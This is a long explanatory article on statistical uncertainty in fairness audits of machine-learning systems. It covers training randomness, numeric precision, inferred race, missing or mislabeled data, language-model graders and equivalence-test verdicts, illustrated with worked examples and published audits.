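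Noise from a small test set cannot explain most of the variation in the speech study. If the runs err independently on each recording, this noise cannot exceed the ordinary sampling error for independent recordings, because it arises only from recordings on which the runs disagree. The spread that Ginjala and colleagues found for Black speakers was about four times that error. They also enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and its smallest group from 51 to 1,500. The bootstrap interval for the ratio of highest to lowest error rate became nine times narrower. Noise from a small test set would have shrunk too, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed (1.27 before, 1.22 after).

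Some of these differences reflect model quality rather than fairness. The accent ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, so changing the seed mainly made the model better or worse. For the normalized gap by ethnicity, the correlation was only 0.31.

### More data, and the limit of six seeds

The random seed mattered less when Ginjala and colleagues trained on 960 hours that included more varied recordings. The standard deviation due to the seed exceeded that due to compression in 23 of 30 combinations of attribute and measure at 460 hours, and in six at 960 hours. For the normalized gap by ethnicity, the ratio of the seed's standard deviation to compression's fell from 2.82 to 1.08.

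The amount of data alone does not seem to explain the change. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Going through the same data three times instead of once also increased the variation.

They turned the variation into a rule for comparing two systems, each trained only once. Both results contain training noise, so the difference must exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations. For the normalized gap by ethnicity at 460 hours, the standard deviation was 0.108, so the threshold was 0.30. But six runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the results are normally distributed, the true threshold could be from about 0.18 to 0.70.

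Ginjala and colleagues describe their figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One estimate in their table is that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the accent ratio would take 94 training runs per system, which they describe as "more than anyone will train".

They also checked their own earlier benchmark of released speech systems, which compared 36 pairs. On Common Voice, the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero for only five pairs by accent and none by gender. On Fair-Speech, which has about 11 times as much labeled data, the interval excluded zero for 47% to 78% of pairs, depending on the attribute. These intervals cover only sampling error, so most of the Common Voice intervals included zero even without accounting for training variability.

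### How the finding developed

Fixing the seed does not make training fully repeatable. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* covers 22 techniques for reducing bias and five baselines, all retrained with the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed. Fairness measures still varied by up to 12.6%. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that one model could therefore comply with an American legal threshold while another trained the same way violated it. In an example from Qian's 2022 poster about the experiments, the first run measured 17.9% and the rerun 20.4%, on either side of a 20% threshold from one US legal case. In 53 of 154 experiments, the technique for reducing bias made the results more variable.

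In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested which sources of randomness in training make fairness gaps vary. They trained small neural networks on tasks such as predicting from census data whether a person has a high income. For each network, they measured the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate, then averaged the two. They trained 50 networks with everything random, 50 in which only the starting weights varied and 50 in which only the order of the training examples varied.

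Changing the order of the training data alone produced about as much variation as changing everything, while changing the starting weights alone produced much less. During training, the gaps of networks with the same data order rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for networks with the same starting weights but different data orders. The speech experiments fit this pattern, since switching off dropout left 78% of the variation between seeds.

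Predictions for small groups changed the most during later training. High-earning women were the rarest combination of sex and income in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed was nearly twice that of any other combination. Ganesh and colleagues also found that the most recent examples have the most influence. They could widen or narrow the gap by choosing the order of examples in a single extra pass through the data, with little effect on overall performance. A developer could do the same just before an audit, and the result would be correct for that model but a poor guide to the next version.

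Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead. They drew 101 bootstrap samples from a training set, trained a model on each and compared the models' predictions for the same people. They did this for each of ten splits of the data into training and test sets. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models make the same prediction for a person. For one type of model trained on the COMPAS records, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning more than 18% of the models differed from the majority prediction. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly.

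When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, most of the error-rate gaps between groups in popular fairness datasets were small. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate averaged 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people, a gap of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. An older census dataset was an exception, where models missed 11.6% of positives among men and 5.3% among women.

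This is a serious problem for papers that demonstrate a fairness technique on a few trained models, because the gap they claim to remove may be specific to those models. The finding is less reassuring about software in use, because a company normally deploys one model, and Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had very different error rates for the same group. Their results don't contradict ProPublica's, which concerned the scores of the COMPAS tool itself rather than new models trained on the defendants' records.

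### Different splits of the same data

Researchers with small datasets often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until every part has been the test set. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, did this with 10,000 different divisions of a German credit dataset. Gaps in true positive rate varied more across the divisions than accuracy did.

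The ten test results are not independent, because any two of the training sets share most of their data. Barrainkua and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the counts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results. An auditor would make a similar adjustment for several records from one person. If ρ is 0.1, a common assumption, 1,000 tested people count as 526.

They then calculate the probability that one method is better than another on both accuracy and fairness. In one comparison, the method that appeared better had 73% accuracy and a 5-point gap, against 71% and 11 points for the other. The probability that it was really better on both was 0.305, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if a coin toss decided each. This probability ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 across the five comparisons in the main text.

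A method can be almost certainly fairer than another even when it is unlikely to be both fairer and more accurate. In a comparison on census data, one method had a 0.30 probability of being better on both measures and a 0.69 probability of being fairer but less accurate, so its probability of being fairer was about 0.99.

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, separate four sources of uncertainty: outcomes that no model could predict, the estimation of the model's parameters, the choice of model, and the sample of data. They propose a nested bootstrap that covers estimation and sampling:

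1. The computer draws a new sample from the whole dataset and splits it into a training part and a validation part.
2. It repeatedly resamples the training part and refits the model each time.
3. It measures each refitted model's unfairness on the validation part.
4. It repeats all of this with new samples from the whole dataset.

With 100 outer samples and 20 inner ones, as in some of their simulations, this requires refitting the model 2,000 times. An auditor who has only the finished model cannot refit it, so they cannot measure the uncertainty from estimating or choosing the model.

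Panero and colleagues applied the method to models with a built-in limit on how much race, sex and age could contribute to the predictions. The unfairness of the refitted models was centered near the limit, but some exceeded it. A developer who sets a limit during training therefore still has to check on new data whether the model stays within it.

In the COMPAS data, the coefficient intervals for models with limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, and Panero and colleagues conclude that the two models are indistinguishable. This repeats the error of inferring from overlapping intervals that two estimates can't be told apart, and the error is worse here because both models were fitted to the same records.

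### The same weights on different hardware

The same trained model can give different decisions on different computers. Chips and software round numbers in different ways, so a score just above the cutoff on one machine may fall just below it on another. *Same Model, Different People* kept the models, records and cutoffs fixed and varied how the computer ran the models, using tasks based on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. The table shows how many of one language model's 204,204 decisions differed from those of a very precise 64-bit calculation.

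| Arithmetic | Decisions changed | Computing cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32, which rounds some inputs more coarsely | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 586 | $5.63 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format, with different software | 3,654 | $12.40 |

TF32, which changes only the arithmetic, altered no fairness verdict in the main analysis. The 16-bit and 8-bit setups, which can also round the stored weights or use different software, altered some. The researchers counted a gap of up to 5 percentage points as a pass, which gave 60 pass-fail verdicts for this language model and two simpler types of model. The lower-precision setups changed six of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained 5 points and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

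The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results. It also partly reflects how close the gaps were to 5 points, since the 17 closest include the same six. For a second, larger language model, the researchers fixed the rule in advance, and the lower-precision setups changed two of the five verdicts whose interval contained 5 points and none of the other 15. An exploratory analysis with a different cutoff for the first language model found one exception, a verdict that changed even though its interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

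An auditor who had printed the sampling intervals would therefore have described all six of the altered verdicts as unsettled to begin with.

The larger model's results also show why a changed verdict may not mean a fairer model. The model failed in 32-bit arithmetic, with a gap of 5.7 points between men's and women's selection rates, and passed in the 8-bit setup, with a gap of 4.2 points. But the 8-bit version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version. When the researchers made the 8-bit version select the same number of people as the 32-bit version, its gap was 5.4 points and it failed.

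Retraining had a larger effect than arithmetic. Retraining a small neural network with a new seed changed 3.4% to 8.0% of its decisions, depending on the task, and moved one gap by 5.9 points. It also changed six of that network's 60 verdicts, all six about statistical significance or equivalence rather than the 5-point limit.

### Asking a language model the same question twice

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical system received each prompt twice. The system changed its action in 8.7% of pairs overall and in 17.9% of pairs that tested its caution about controlled substances. If an auditor changes a patient's race in such a prompt and 10% of the decisions change, randomness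 alone could explain the changes. But random changes go in both directions, so with enough repetitions an auditor can still detect a small average difference between races.

Single runs are especially unreliable for individual questions. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which tests language models in Filipino, two runs of one model had a bias score of −1.00 on a prompt where the average over all runs was 0.07. Averages over many prompts are steadier. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the averages for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 varied 5 to 18 times less between repeated runs than between different ways of signaling a user's identity, such as a name.

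### When an interval for one model is enough

An outside auditor cannot retrain a company's model without its code and training data. The company may find retraining too expensive. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train one model of GPT-3's quality, so 50 runs would cost more than $22 million.

They suggest saving a copy of the model after each pass through the data and comparing the copies, instead of training the model many times. In their experiments, the gaps in copies from a single run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps from 200 separate runs. Using 50 copies from one run instead of 50 runs takes a fiftieth of the computation. But their networks were small and trained for 300 passes through the data. Ginjala and colleagues' main runs made only one pass, so they have no later copies to compare.

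Some systems vary very little between runs. In *Fairness Theatre*, repeating the whole procedure with 20 seeds left every result by gender and residency unchanged. Among the age groups, results changed only for people whose age was unknown, where the false positive rate varied by half a percentage point. A developer whose model takes little compute to train can check how much its results vary by retraining it a few times.

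When an audit concerns one particular model, as in New York's hiring audits or a court's review of a risk score already in use, the confidence interval only needs to cover sampling error. This is because people's results come from that model, not from the others that the same training might have produced. If the owner later moves the model to different hardware or lower precision, the auditor can run the same test records again and check whether any results change. Retraining produces a new model, which needs a new audit.

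The sampling interval alone can't show that one training method is fairer than another or predict the next version's gap. It can also mislead if a developer trains 20 models and submits the one with the smallest gap on the audit data, because part of that model's advantage is probably luck. The auditor then has to test the model on people whose records weren't used to choose it.

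## Studies of missing group data and unreliable outcome labels

When records put people in the wrong group or list the wrong outcome, a larger test set only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong gap.

Suppose an algorithm is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a gap of 0.10. In the auditor's data, 10% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's errors. The accuracy for recorded group A is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.89. For recorded group B it is 0.81, so the auditor measures a gap of 0.08. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two shares of misplaced people, here 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

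Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, gives the coverage of a 95% interval that is centered on the wrong value:

coverage = Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν)

Here ν is the bias (0.02 in the example) divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table applies the formula to the example.

| People in each recorded group | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true gap of 0.10 |
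|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.036 to 0.124 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.058 to 0.102 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 0.066 to 0.094 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 0.076 to 0.084 | Practically none |

### Guessing race from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except on mortgages, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Auditors therefore often infer race from other data. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), described in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). It starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the census who has the person's surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. For example, a surname might belong to equal numbers of Black and White people. If an area is home to 3% of the country's Black population and 1% of its White population, BISG gives a 75%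 probability that a resident with that surname is Black. A US regulator used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file. They assigned each voter to the most probable racial group. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% White. About a third of the voters who had reported being Black were labeled White.

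They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Misclassifying some voters' race should shrink that gap. Premiums for voters labeled Black would average $2.08 above the true White average, because some of those voters are White, and premiums for voters labeled White would average $0.37 above it, because some of those voters are not, leaving a gap of $1.71. But Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42 with inferred race.

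The likely reason is that inferred race and premium both depend on address. A Black voter in a mostly White ZIP code is more likely to get the wrong label, so the voters labeled Black come disproportionately from ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums seem to be higher. After adjusting for age, sex and local economic conditions, the estimate was still higher with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

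An auditor therefore can't assume that using inferred race understates a gap, although McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, report that it generally does. They propose a correction that assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. In a test on party registration, the correction reduced the error by up to 84%.

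Auditors can also keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group. Kurbucz simulated 8,000 people in four groups, with accurate membership probabilities for each person. For the comparison that the data were least informative about, intervals based on the probabilities had 95% coverage. Assigning people to their most likely group made the intervals 39% narrower but reduced coverage to 1%.

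Results on real data were more mixed. The table shows turnout gaps relative to White voters, in standard deviations of turnout, among 464,700 voters in one North Carolina county, after adjusting for precinct.

| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Most likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

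The probabilities recovered the two large gaps almost fully but recovered almost none of the small one for Black voters. They also failed badly in an audit of census incomes, where Kurbucz predicted race partly from occupation. For one combination of the racial gaps, the estimate was −0.58 with a standard error of 0.08, compared with −0.08 from recorded race. Occupation predicts income even among people of the same race, so the method attributed some of occupation's effect to race.

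Auditors working from photographs have to choose which groups to compare. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes work that labels visible skin type instead of race. This can be the better choice if skin type is what affects the software, but a legal audit may still need the gap by race. A small gap between inferred racial groups doesn't show that the real gap is small. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that an algorithm can be fair to the inferred groups and unfair to the real ones.

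### Records with no group at all

Many auditors drop people whose group is unknown. Suppose a model's accuracy on a test set is 0.90 for 4,000 people in group A, 0.80 for 4,000 in group B, and 0.85 for 2,000 whose group is unknown. Dropping the last 2,000 gives a gap of 0.10 between A and B.

The auditor can instead work out the most extreme possibilities. If everyone the algorithm got right among the 2,000 belongs to A and everyone it got wrong belongs to B, the accuracies are 0.93 and 0.74, a gap of 0.19. The opposite assignment gives a gap of −0.02. The true gap could be anywhere in between, and a test set a hundred times larger with the same proportions would give the same range. With only 5% of people unknown, the range would be 0.07 to 0.12. (Gerchick and colleagues' worst-case figures for New York's hiring audits follow the same logic.)

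Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether missing race and sex data change which of five training methods an audit recommends, but derived no such bounds. Tomar used four prediction tasks from American census surveys and hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels, either at random or mostly in the smaller groups. Tomar trained the models without the hidden labels but used the complete labels to calculate every gap.

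Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 54%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the new seed also drew different records. When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed 60% of the time. Some of those changes were between identical models, because two of the methods then produced the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 44%. The experiment suggests that the choice of method is unstable even with full data. It can't show how much error missing labels would add to a measured gap, because the auditor always knew everyone's group when measuring it.

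### A range that remains with unlimited data

Sometimes one dataset contains decisions and ZIP codes, and another, such as the census, contains race and ZIP codes, but nobody can link individuals across the two. Kallus and colleagues prove that such data generally can't determine the gap between groups, however large both datasets are.

If 40% of loan applicants in a ZIP code are Black, 60% are White and the bank approves 80% of all applicants, the share who are both Black and approved can't exceed 40%, the smaller of 40% and 80%. It also can't be less than 40% + 80% − 100%, or 20%, because only 20% of applicants were rejected. The approval rate for Black applicants is therefore between 50% and 100%. If it is 50%, the bank approved every White applicant, and the White approval rate is 50 points higher. If it is 100%, the bank approved 67% of White applicants, and the White approval rate is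 33 points lower.

ZIP codes that predict race well narrow the range. Suppose two ZIP codes are the same size, one 95% White with 80% approval and the other 95% Black with 70% approval. Adding up the limits for each gives a gap between 0 and 20 points in favor of White applicants. A common shortcut gives a single figure of 9 points by assuming that race made no difference to approval within a ZIP code, but the auditor wanted to find out whether it did.

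The auditor also has to estimate both ends of the range from a sample, which adds sampling error. To account for this, Kallus and colleagues subtract 1.96 standard errors from the lower end and add the same number of standard errors to the upper end. In large samples, the widened interval contains the whole range at least 95% of the time. More data shrinks the added margins, but the range itself remains.

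They tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to connect the two datasets. The ranges for approval gaps were wide, and all of them included both zero and the true gap. Sampling error added little to their width. Surnames, which the data lacked, would probably have narrowed the ranges.

A second example, with 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, was more informative. The algorithm predicted who needed a high dose. The researchers did not know the race of any patient in the dosage data, but genetic variants linked to both race and dosage connected the datasets. The whole range for the gap in true positive rate between Asian patients and the others was below zero, so the algorithm missed a larger share of the Asian patients who needed a high dose.

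An auditor who reports the middle of the range as an estimate can be far from the true gap. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated 25,000 cases with three yes-or-no variables and averaged all the selection-rate gaps compatible with each pair of datasets. The mean error of this average was only −0.002, and they call it a reasonably accurate approximation. But the standard deviation of the error was 0.15, so an auditor with one pair of datasets could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The ranges always contained the true gap, and their average width was 0.57.

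### Wrong outcomes and unseen outcomes

Errors in the outcome labels can make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, 200 of them sick, and the algorithm flags 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones in both groups. Doctors diagnosed everyone in group A correctly but missed 50 of the sick patients in group B. If the algorithm flagged 40 of those 50, they appear in the records as false alarms. The false positive rate then appears to be 120/850, or 14%, in B and 10% in A, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to 7 percentage points.

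The true positive rate in B is still 80%, because the patients the doctors missed were no harder for the algorithm to catch than the others. If the doctors had instead missed all 40 patients that the algorithm missed, and 10 more, the algorithm would appear to catch every sick patient in B. The auditor therefore needs to know which cases the doctors got wrong as well as how many.

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the naive solution of measuring the disparity only among accepted applicants. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 500 repaid. If a new algorithm would have approved 450 of those 500, its true positive rate appears to be 90%. It would also have approved 100 of the 400 applicants the officers rejected, but the bank doesn't know how many of those 400 would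 have repaid.

If those 100 would all have defaulted and the other 300 would all have repaid, the algorithm's true positive rate is 450/800, or 56%. In the opposite case, it is 550/600, or 92%. Two groups with these figures would show no gap among accepted applicants, but the true gap could be up to 35 points in either direction.

The auditor can train a model to predict the missing outcomes, but this assumes that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same records. That may be wrong if loan officers noticed something the records don't include.

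### Language models as graders

Auditors increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, which produces outcome labels cheaply but with some errors. Suppose a chatbot answers questions from speakers of two dialects, and 80% of its answers are correct for each group. The grader marks 95% of the correct answers as correct for the first group but only 85% for the second, perhaps because its training data contained less of the second dialect. It also marks 10% of the wrong answers as correct for both groups. The measured accuracy is then 78% for the first group (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) and 70% for the second (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10).

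Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the grader accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − f) / (s − f)

This gives (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85 for the first group and (0.70 − 0.10)/0.75 for the second, both 0.80.

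In practice, the auditor has to estimate *s* and *f* from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. If *p* is the apparent accuracy over *n* answers, θ is the corrected accuracy, and people have graded *m₁* correct and *m₀* wrong answers, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Suppose the language model grades 10,000 answers per group and people grade a random 200 per group, about 160 of them correct. Without the correction, the interval for the gap is 6.8 to 9.2 points, convincing evidence of a disparity that doesn't exist. With it, the interval is typically about −7.6 to 7.6. Grading a million more answers with the language model would hardly change that margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-graded sample. In fact, the auditor could have ignored the language model and used only the 200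 human grades per group, for a margin of 7.8 points. (Lee and colleagues' full formula also adds a few imaginary observations, for the same reason as Wilson's interval.)

To reduce human grading, an auditor might estimate *s* and *f* once and use them for both groups. With the average *s* of 0.90, the corrected accuracies would be 0.85 and 0.75, a gap of 10 points, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected estimate.

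Fiedler (2026) studied this problem for comparisons between two models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The algebra is the same for two groups of people. Fiedler recommends checking *s* − *f*, known as Youden's J, separately for each side of the comparison. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

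Checking whether J differs between groups also takes a lot of data. In the dialect example, J is 0.85 for one group and 0.75 for the other, but with 200 human grades per group, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.15 on either side and would usually include zero. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction.

### What an auditor can report instead

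When the error rate in the records is unknown, an auditor can use a sensitivity analysis to show how the conclusion depends on that rate. The table shows one for the example at the start of this section, with 5,000 people in each recorded group and a measured gap of 0.08.

| Assumed share of each recorded group that belongs to the other | Estimated true gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.066 to 0.094 |
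| 5% | 0.089 | 0.073 to 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.083 to 0.117 |
| 20% | 0.133 | 0.110 to 0.157 |

With a tolerance margin of 0.10, the algorithm passes if the records are perfect and fails if a fifth of each group is recorded in the wrong group. The auditor can report that range and explain which error rates seem plausible. Asking a random sample of people for their race would narrow the range, but the interval would then have to include the uncertainty from that sample. The table also assumes that the recording mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's errors, and Xin and colleagues' insurance data show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

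When group labels or outcomes are missing, the auditor can report the worst-case range, widened for sampling error, next to any single estimate. In the example with 2,000 people of unknown group, that range is roughly −0.04 to 0.20. Narrowing the range requires an explicit assumption, such as a limit on how much the makeup of the people whose group is unknown differs from that of the people whose group is known.

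Audits should also report the share of records with known group membership next to the gap. An auditor usually knows how often the algorithm was wrong about people whose group is unknown, and can report that error rate too. If it is much higher than for everyone else, dropping these people clearly matters, but a similar rate does not show that dropping them is harmless. In the example, accuracy for the 2,000 people of unknown group was exactly the average of the other two groups' accuracies, and the gap could still have been anything from −0.02 to 0.19.

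Tomar proposes nine items that every audit should disclose, including the number of records with unknown group membership, which New York already requires, and whether membership is more likely to be missing for some groups than for others. None of the nine is a confidence interval or a bound for the gap, so an audit could disclose all nine and still leave readers unable to tell how large the gap might be.

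## Single audits that reported intervals and the conclusions they allowed

A confidence interval is easier to act on if the auditor has declared a tolerance margin, the largest gap they will accept. The gap is too large if the whole interval lies outside the margin, and acceptable if the whole interval lies inside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the margin, the audit has not settled whether the gap is acceptable.

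The table applies this rule to five invented results, with a margin of 0.05 in either direction.

| Measured gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.061 to 0.179 | Yes | Beyond the margin |
| 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.031 to 0.149 | Yes | Unresolved |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.014 to 0.046 | Yes | Within the margin |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | −0.019 to 0.039 | No | Within the margin |
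| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.088 to 0.108 | No | Unresolved |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same gap and the same result on an ordinary significance test. Only the fourth supports a claim that the groups are treated alike, because the data in the fifth are also compatible with a gap of twice the margin.

Statisticians call a test for the "within" verdict an equivalence test. The standard version combines two one-sided tests, which must show that the gap is above −0.05 and below 0.05. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether a 90% interval fits inside the margin. Using a 95% interval, as in the table, is slightly stricter.

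A non-significant result can't replace this test, because small groups nearly always produce one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated a subgroup with a true gap of 15 points. The paper's test detected the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 positives, but in only about 9% when it had five. A developer with five positives could therefore report "no significant gap" about nine times out of ten, despite a serious disparity.

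### Anterior's audit of its own software

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* applies the three-verdict rule to 7,166 insurance requests. The software recommends approving a request or passing it to a human, but never denying it. Nurses reviewed the same requests, and the audit counts every disagreement with them as an error by the software.

The table shows the gaps in error rate, in percentage points. Power is the probability of detecting a true gap of 5 points. The last column, calculated from the intervals, gives the smallest margin that contains each interval.

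| Attribute | Requests | Gap | 95% interval | Power | Smallest margin met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | −0.5 | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Age (22–50 or 51 and over) | 6,786 | −0.5 | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Socioeconomic status (guessed from insurance type) | 1,929 | 0.1 | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 | 2.83 |
| Race (White or non-White) | 920 | −0.6 | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 | 4.82 |

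The gaps for race and sex are similar in size, but the interval for race is three and a half times as wide. It fits inside Anterior's 5-point margin with 0.18 points to spare, so the result passes the basic rule. Anterior still called it inconclusive because it also required statistical power of at least 0.80.

The power requirement is not strictly necessary, because an interval inside the margin excludes larger gaps however unlikely such a precise result was beforehand. The extra caution was sensible here, though, because the result no longer passed once Anterior changed the method. Some insurers' guidelines produce more errors than others, so the company recalculated the gap while adjusting for the guideline and one other characteristic. The three adjusted intervals for race were −4.72 to 5.50, −5.01 to 5.69 and −5.79 to 4.67. All three are more than 10 points wide, too wide to fit inside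 the margin wherever they were centered.

Anterior would have had a good chance of a clear pass if roughly twice as many requests had recorded race, assuming no true gap, the same mix of patients and the simpler, unadjusted method. That seems achievable, since the audit had no usable race data for 87% of requests. Anterior recorded a patient's race only if the medical notes stated it, and it merged everyone who wasn't White into one group. Even a narrow interval would therefore not have shown the error rate for Black patients or any gap among patients whose notes don't mention race.

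All three authors work for Anterior, which chose the margin, the groups and the definition of an error. Outsiders might have chosen differently, though the company deserves some credit for declining a pass that its basic rule allowed. A 5-point margin is generous when error rates are around 6%, because software that made mistakes on 5.8% of women's requests and 10.7% of men's could pass. The findings for sex and age would also meet a 2-point margin, but the finding for socioeconomic status would not.

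The audit's error total combines wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money, with unnecessary referrals to a human, which may delay a patient's treatment. One group could therefore have more delays and fewer wrong approvals than another without any gap appearing in the total.

Five points is a popular margin in quite different settings. El Kacemi and colleagues registered a 0.05 reduction in the gap between prediction rates as the smallest worthwhile improvement in their legal model, and *Same Model, Different People* uses 5 points for income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The same gap probably doesn't do the same harm in all of these settings. The figure looks like a convention, like the 5% significance level, so auditors should explain why it suits their case. Publishing the interval helps, because readers can then apply a different margin themselves.

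### Eighteen students of unknown gender

*Fairness Theatre* shows that an audit can sometimes reach a firm conclusion about a very small group. An Ontario college used a vendor's model to identify students at risk of dropping out. The researchers could not access that model, so they used the college's records to build a replica that predicts whether students will complete their programs on time. Of the 42,138 students in the test set, 42 had "unknown" gender.

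Among students who completed their programs, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of women, 93.1% of men and 66.7% of students of unknown gender. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 students of unknown gender completed their programs, and that the model correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18. Wilson's method gives an interval from 44% to 84% for the 66.7% rate.

The interval for these students is wide, but it excludes the rate for men. Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from 9 to 49 percentage points, which leaves the gap's size much less certain than its existence, but the whole interval lies above a 5-point margin. If the model recognized these students as reliably as it recognizes men, it would miss six or more out of 18 only about once in 1,000 audits. The researchers examined several groups, which weakens the evidence a little, but chance is still an unlikely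 explanation.

The group's small size also weakens the evidence that the fairness corrections helped. Three of them raised the group's rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student.

A second measure, the share of non-completing students whom the model wrongly predicted would succeed, leads to a different verdict. These students needed help but would not have been contacted. The rate was 29% for students of unknown gender (7 of 24), 41% for men and 56% for women. The unknown-gender group appears to do better than men, but the interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse to 26 points better, so with a 5-point margin the comparison is unresolved.

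The "unknown" category also combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students whose records were incomplete. The audit shows that the model often underestimates students in this category, but not which of these groups are affected.

### Which findings survived in a speech benchmark

An auditor can blame the wrong attribute for a performance gap even when the gap's confidence interval excludes zero. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, show this with Fair-Speech, the collection of recordings from 593 speakers discussed earlier. They tested three publicly available speech recognizers and first compared error rates one attribute at a time. Men had about twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group. Several groups of non-native speakers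 had lower error rates than average, while native English speakers had a slightly higher one.

These results looked suspicious because voices change little in middle age and other studies have found much smaller differences between men and women. Men in Fair-Speech are also far more likely than women to be Black, so a gap by race could appear as a gap by gender.

Herron and colleagues therefore compared groups that matched on every recorded attribute except one. The average differences by age and gender were no longer significant. The disadvantage for Black speakers remained in all three recognizers, which makes the finding more credible because retraining one recognizer with a new seed can change such a gap considerably. The matched comparison also helped explain the odd result for native speakers. Black native speakers had higher error rates than every other group, and being a native speaker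 otherwise made no consistent difference.

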